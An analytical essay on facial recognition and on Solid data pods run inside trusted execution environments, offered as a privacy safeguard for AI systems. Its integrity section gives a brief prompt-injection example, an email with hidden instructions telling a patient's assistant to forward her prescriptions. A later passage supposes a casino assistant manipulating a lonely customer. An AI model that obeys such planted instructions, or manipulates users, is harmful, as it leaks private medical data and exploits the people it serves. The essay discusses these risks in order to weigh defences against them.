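Algorithms have improved a lot, though. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best systems now make an error about once in 1,000 attempts, depending on conditions, and some evaluations show error rates halving roughly every two years. A 2023 accuracy result of 99.9% came from mugshots, which are frontal and well lit. Accuracy is much lower on surveillance images, and harder to measure, so a court can learn very little from that figure about a match to a hooded man like the one in Gatlin's case. Systems still make more errors on Black people, women, East Asians and older people, and the Federation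 of American Scientists expects developers to reduce these gaps in the near term but not to close them.

### When the match is right

After Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested for theft, the ACLU's *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart* described facial recognition as "dangerous when wrong" and "dangerous when right". The second danger needs different remedies. Strict thresholds, clear pictures and independent evidence before an arrest would all have protected Williams, but they would not have helped Sergei Abanichev, who threw an empty paper cup at a protest in Moscow in 2019.

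*Clearview AI's First Amendment*, a note in the Texas Law Review, reports that one of the city's 189,000 facial recognition cameras identified him correctly. Nine police officers came to his flat a week later. The authorities eventually dropped the charges, but he had already spent a month in prison, and he stayed away from the next year's protest. Only limits on where the police may use such cameras and whom they may look for would have helped him.

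Democracies scan crowds as well. London's Metropolitan Police scanned around 4 million faces in a year, nearly all belonging to people they weren't looking for. Private buyers are getting similar tools. Amazon's Ring announced Familiar Faces, a doorbell feature that EFF warns scans everyone who approaches the camera. In a February 2026 letter, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked regulators to block Meta's plan for glasses that would tell wearers who is around them.

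Ottenheimer discussed tracking briefly at Kiwicon. He cited the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's warning about algorithms that are widespread, secret and destructive, and applied the first two words to cameras and police sensors. But his police example was software for monitoring tweets, and when he discussed recognizing people, he mostly objected that machines make mistakes. Vendors can answer that objection with better test scores, and they have been doing so. Greater accuracy would not resolve his complaint about consent, because even a system that made no mistakes would be using people's faces without their permission.

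## User control of data as a safeguard against harmful AI

Ottenheimer's answer to the problem of consent is to keep personal data where an AI system has to ask for it. He thinks this would also make AI safer. The argument in his writing on Solid runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems use personal data to make decisions about people and, increasingly, to act for them.
2. Organisations that hold other people's data can misuse it, get it wrong or let somebody alter it.
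3. People who control their own data can limit how AI systems use it and can correct it.
4. So giving people control of their data reduces the harm that AI does.

He made this case alone in *Gen AI will fail until we hold it accountable for data integrity breaches*, a 2023 Inrupt post, and in his interview with Datanami two months later. In the post, he asked whether an assistant that also works for its maker is a "double agent". He made the case again with Schneier in their IEEE Spectrum essay and in *The Return to Identity-First Architecture*, which Schneier reposted on his site as *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency*.

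The conclusion can apply only to harm that involves personal data. A pod wouldn't protect a pedestrian from a driverless car that fails to detect her, because the car doesn't use her records.

### Wrong and outdated records

There is good evidence that organisations often hold wrong data. Ottenheimer and Schneier cite a 2019 audit of data brokers, companies that compile and sell profiles of people, in which at least 40% of the attributes in the brokers' profiles were "not at all" accurate. They also write that the journalist Julia Angwin sent corrections to the major brokers, but many of the errors came back within six months.

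One of their examples is wrong. They write that police killed Breonna Taylor in Louisville in 2020 after bad data led officers to the wrong house. But the warrant named her apartment, and a former detective later admitted helping to falsify the application for it. Taylor could not have prevented that by correcting a record.

Ottenheimer told Datanami that large retailers he had worked with copied customer data from one internal database into others to meet security requirements, and the copies soon stopped matching. With a pod, a company would read the customer's current address each time instead of "chasing 500 versions of you around the Web".

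This works only if the company agrees to read the pod. A broker that makes money from its own profiles has little reason to prefer Angwin's version, so she would probably also need a law requiring the broker to use it.

Some readers of the reposted essay had the opposite worry, that people would invent records. One asked whether he could now call himself an admiral with a law degree. Ottenheimer and Schneier would have a doctor or university sign each record cryptographically, so that anyone can detect a later change. But this takes some control away from the pod's owner, because a patient can't correct a mistaken diagnosis herself and has to persuade the doctor to sign a new one, much as she does today.

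Ottenheimer also told Datanami that pods would make it easier to remove information from AI models. He compared removing a remark from a company's huge model to getting spilled ink out of water, but said that with a small model trained in a pod, "you can start over". This is reasonable for a personal model, but wiping the pod does not change a shared model already trained on the person's data.

### Integrity and AI agents

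AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, so an agent with a wrong bank balance may make a payment before anybody notices. This is why Schneier and Ottenheimer put integrity first. In their IEEE Spectrum essay, which Schneier on Security also carries, they divide it into four kinds:

- Input integrity means that the data entering a system is authentic and of good quality.
- Processing integrity means that the system transforms the data correctly.
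- Storage integrity means that the data stays correct while the system stores and transmits it.
- Contextual integrity means that the data goes only where people would expect, given the setting in which they shared it.

A smart speaker that turns family conversations into advertising profiles breaches contextual integrity, even if it records every word correctly. User control helps most with this kind of breach, because the owner of a pod can deny the advertiser access.

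User control helps less with the other kinds, and several of the disasters in the essay had nothing to do with who held the data. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program gave thruster data in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. The essay makes a strong case for integrity but a weaker one for Solid as the way to achieve it.

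### A question about health records

Solid on its own can't stop an application from keeping the data it reads. Inrupt and the Open Data Institute (ODI), the non-profit that now looks after Solid, suggested attaching machine-readable terms to the data, so that a person could take a company to court for breaking them. They made this suggestion in EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026), a set of answers to questions from a July webinar.

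Ottenheimer's more technical solution is to run the AI model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside it. He wrote an Inrupt paper on the idea, *Building Trustworthy, Hyper-personal AI Systems*, and set out a six-step version for a health app in his 2025 Solid conference slides, *Privacy Preserving Solid LLMs*.

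Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether her new blood pressure tablets could be making her dizzy. Her pod holds her prescriptions, blood pressure readings and psychiatric notes, but she has given the assistant access only to the prescriptions and readings.

Before sending any of her data, software on her phone checks the pod server by sending it a fresh challenge. The server's processor replies with an attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which code is running in the TEE. The reply answers that particular challenge, so nobody can reuse an old one. It also contains a short fingerprint calculated from the code, which changes if anyone alters it. If the fingerprint matches that of the expected version, the phone sets up an encrypted connection.

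The pod server then checks the machine running the model, including its graphics processor, in the same way. If the machine passes, the two exchange encryption keys, and the server releases the prescriptions and readings but not the psychiatric notes. The hardware keeps its memory encrypted while the model produces an answer, which returns to her phone over the encrypted connection.

The model's machine should then discard the records. None of the six steps covers this, so it depends on the program's code. Ottenheimer calls for reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the published source code and confirm that it gives the same fingerprint. They can also read the code to check whether the program saves the records. Without that inspection, the patient may be able to confirm which program she is using but not whether it keeps her records.

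Ottenheimer puts the slowdown from memory encryption at 15–20%, and tests of *MemTrust* (2026), a similar design for the stored memories of AI assistants, found an overhead below 20%. His design also ran on a single graphics processor, which limited it to models of up to about 70 billion parameters. He used Llama 3.3, released in 2024.

Ottenheimer also offers a setup where only the model runs in a TEE and the pod server is ordinary. The patient would then presumably have to trust the pod's host again. Cattoire (2025), in *Enhancing privacy in the Solid protocol through Attribute-Based Encryption*, considers that trust a significant problem for health records and built an extension to Solid to reduce it.

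### What attestation proves

An attestation shows that a genuine processor is running a particular piece of code. It doesn't show that the code is safe, that the patient's prescriptions are accurate or that the model has answered correctly. If the pharmacy recorded the wrong dose, the model will use it, because keeping the data private doesn't correct it. Ottenheimer accepted much of this in a March 2025 email to Dave Raggett of the W3C, *Re: Slides on technical implications for EU AI Act*. He wrote that a trusted execution environment (TEE) "is only one step" and doesn't solve integrity errors or model bias.

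Ottenheimer was less cautious on his blog, flyingpenguin. *Solid TEE is the Antidote to Simon's Lethal AI Trifecta* responds to a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out. Ottenheimer claimed that with Solid and a trusted execution environment (TEE), "misconfiguration becomes cryptographically impossible". But a patient can still share a whole folder by mistake, and the hardware will allow the access she granted.

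A stranger can also trick the assistant. Suppose the patient lets it read and send email, and the stranger sends her a message with hidden instructions to forward her prescriptions. The assistant already has permission to do everything the instructions require. Ottenheimer would process the email in a separate context and require a signature from her Solid identity before any data leaves. These rules are sensible, but the TEE doesn't supply them. Developers have to write software that keeps the contexts apart, which is difficult when a task needs both the email and the prescriptions. If the assistant asks her to approve every message, she may start approving them out of habit.

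The hardware has weaknesses too. TEEs don't have a particularly strong security record, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and they shift trust from the cloud company to the chipmaker. The AMD technology in Ottenheimer's design encrypts memory deterministically, so the same contents in the same place always produce the same encrypted text. Repeated values can therefore reveal information, as they can in MongoDB's encrypted fields.

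In 2025, academic researchers attached cheap equipment to the memory of servers and, on some Intel machines, extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can forge proof that a machine is secure. Chipmakers generally don't promise to stop such physical attacks. But Ottenheimer wants the TEE to keep out the company that runs the server, and that company's employees have the easiest physical access to the machine.

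### Cameras and scraped photographs

A pod doesn't protect photographs that Clearview has already copied from the web, or data that its owner never held, such as Flock's licence plate records.

Pods might have kept some of the photographs out of Clearview's reach if people had used them to share holiday pictures with named friends instead of posting the pictures publicly. But friends can repost pictures, and somebody looking for work may want a public photograph. Pods also do nothing about pictures that strangers or street cameras take.

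### Consent without understanding

Ottenheimer's own writing provides a good argument against relying on people's choices. In the post about Willison's warning, he complained that the industry expects users to make "perfect security decisions about complex tool combinations" and noted that even professionals regularly get them wrong. Solid also requires users to make a decision whenever an application requests access. A reader of Schneier's blog described helping three people who shop online and use email but can't cope with two-factor authentication. They would probably struggle with a pod as well.

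Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) say in *Data Portability Revisited* that people's control over their data today is partial and often illusory, citing the legal scholar Daniel Solove on the fictions of consent. They want individuals to have much more control, but classify pods as an "enterprise-centric" approach. One of them co-founded Prifina, another personal data company, so they aren't neutral about the alternatives.

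Good defaults can spare people most permission decisions. Spadea, Carta and colleagues, in *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI* (2026), propose a system that refuses every request its user hasn't allowed and explains permissions in plain language. The EDM Association panel suggested that pod providers could keep lists of approved applications, or that independent services could warn people about bad ones, though it acknowledged that such warning services don't exist yet.

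Such measures would help, but people would then depend on whoever compiles the lists. Clear explanations also don't give a borrower much choice if the lender requires the data. The Canadian commissioners dealt with this problem better in the Tim Hortons case by holding that consent couldn't make an inappropriate purpose acceptable.

### Inferences from other people's data

Suppose a lender trains a model on the records of people who agreed to share them, and the model learns that people of a certain age, income and region often get into financial trouble. The lender can then apply the model to a woman who shared no records for training, as long as the lender knows her age, income and region.

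Privacy techniques don't prevent this. Spadea and colleagues use differential privacy, which limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. The procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, any result is at most about 1.1 times as likely with the person's data as without it. In practice, the software caps the size of each contribution to the model and adds random noise.

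This protects contributors, because the finished model reveals little that depends on any one person's records. It also means the model would be almost the same if any one of them withdrew. The lender will reach nearly the same conclusion about the woman whether or not she contributes, so controlling her own records can't prevent the inference.

Ottenheimer could reply that the lender still needs some facts about the applicant to apply the model, and that she can keep those in her pod. This works for facts the lender can't find elsewhere. But the lender will usually have her address and income from the application form, and may treat a refusal to share more as a bad sign. Rules on what lenders may infer would protect her more reliably.

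### Privacy as a justification for surveillance

Rui-Jie Yew, Lucy Qin and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argue in *You Still See Me* (2024) that privacy techniques can help companies extract more data while appearing to comply with the law. One of their examples is private set intersection, which lets two organisations find out which people appear in both their databases. Because the other records stay hidden, both organisations can say they protected privacy.

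Ottenheimer's design could serve a similar purpose. An insurer with no right to a customer's medical file might ask to have a model in a TEE read it and answer only whether she is likely to need expensive treatment. No employee would read the file, but the insurer could raise her premium based on a one-word answer. Ottenheimer's slides present verifiable processing as a way to comply with regulations, and Inrupt tells companies on its product page, *Agentic Wallets*, that they can "reduce liabilities".

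In Solid, a request for access states its purpose, so the customer could refuse the insurer's request and still accept her doctor's. Yew and her colleagues recommend judging privacy techniques by the protection they actually give. Solid gives the customer some protection if she can freely refuse a request, but much less if refusing means losing her insurance.

The insurer does harm here with accurate records that nobody has leaked or altered. Schneier, writing alone in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), argued that AI "can't easily manipulate you" if you can see and correct the data it uses. But a casino's assistant that correctly identifies when a customer feels lonely can manipulate him better than one with a false profile. Schneier and Ottenheimer could call both cases breaches of contextual integrity. Their essay recommends preventing such breaches through data-governance policies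 and limits on what data may be used for, but somebody other than the pod's owner would have to enforce them.

### Solid in 2026

Solid has been slow to spread. One participant in the July 2026 webinar asked what had changed after ten years of struggling with adoption, and the panel pointed to the W3C's work on a related standard and to interest in generative AI. Another participant had signed up for a pod in 2018 and lost access in 2020 when the service suddenly shut down. The panel replied that free pod services were experimental then and that most hosted ones still are.

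The largest figure is for Flanders, where Inrupt says all 6.5 million citizens will be able to activate pods, but there appears to be no published count of how many people use one. In a June presentation, Athumi (2026), the Flemish public data company, put its total benefits at €86.8 million and its costs at €18.5 million. These figures may not be for pods alone, because Athumi also runs data exchanges between businesses. Athumi also told the audience that pods are "not a silver bullet".

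Developers are still settling some of the basics. The Solid project has announced Solid26, its first bundled release of the specifications. In March 2026 Jesse Wright, who leads the work at the ODI, was still surveying which of two permission systems developers had adopted (Wright, 2026). *A consumer personal-AI built on Solid*, posted on the project's forum, described reading any Solid pod as "aspirational" because the software could interpret only data arranged the way its own server arranges it. That weakens the promise that people can easily take their data to another application.

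Large organisations have shown interest for years. ITPro's *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee launches Solid privacy platform for enterprises* named the BBC, the NHS and NatWest as early adopters. In *Privacy for Agentic AI* (2025), Schneier quoted Inrupt's announcement that it had completed a proof of concept with Visa and was setting up a test environment at the company.

The webinar panel assured companies that they wouldn't have to give up their data and offered them a "better 360-degree view of customers". Inrupt may need that pitch to sell Solid, but it means a company that adopts Solid could end up knowing more about its customers than before.

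### Results from AI systems

The available tests of AI systems designed for Solid measure performance, not whether user control reduces harm. Adi, Anggita and Kurniawan describe DIKE-Chat in *Decentralized Generative AI Framework with Solid* (2025). It stores conversations in the user's pod and lets the user switch between language models. They asked it five questions about public transport and scored the answers by hand. DIKE-Chat averaged 4.8 out of 5 for both relevance and avoiding invented facts, while GPT-3.5 scored 5.0 on each. All the models received the same data from Solid, and questions such as how cities can improve public transport hardly need personal data, so the test provides little evidence about the value of a pod.

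Ottenheimer told Datanami that research from Oxford, which he didn't name, showed that AI performs better when the data stays distributed. Spadea and colleagues provide a better comparison for this claim. They predicted financial distress from an American survey using federated learning, in which each data holder trains a model locally and shares only the updates. The federated model had an F1 score of 42.2%, against 42.4% for a model trained centrally on all the data. The F1 score combines the share of flagged people who were in distress with the share of distressed people the model flagged. The federated model was slightly worse at ranking people by risk, scoring 71.4% against 74.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained on one state's data alone had an average F1 score of 33.3%.

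Keeping the data distributed therefore caused little loss of accuracy, but it didn't improve on the central model. The researchers ran these tests before fully integrating the system with Solid.

People can also have some of this control without Solid. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), 15 people took data they had exported from online platforms, removed names and other identifying details, and used AI agents on their own machines to predict Amazon purchases and recommend YouTube videos. But the agents used Anthropic's Claude models, so the participants still had to trust an AI company with the edited data.
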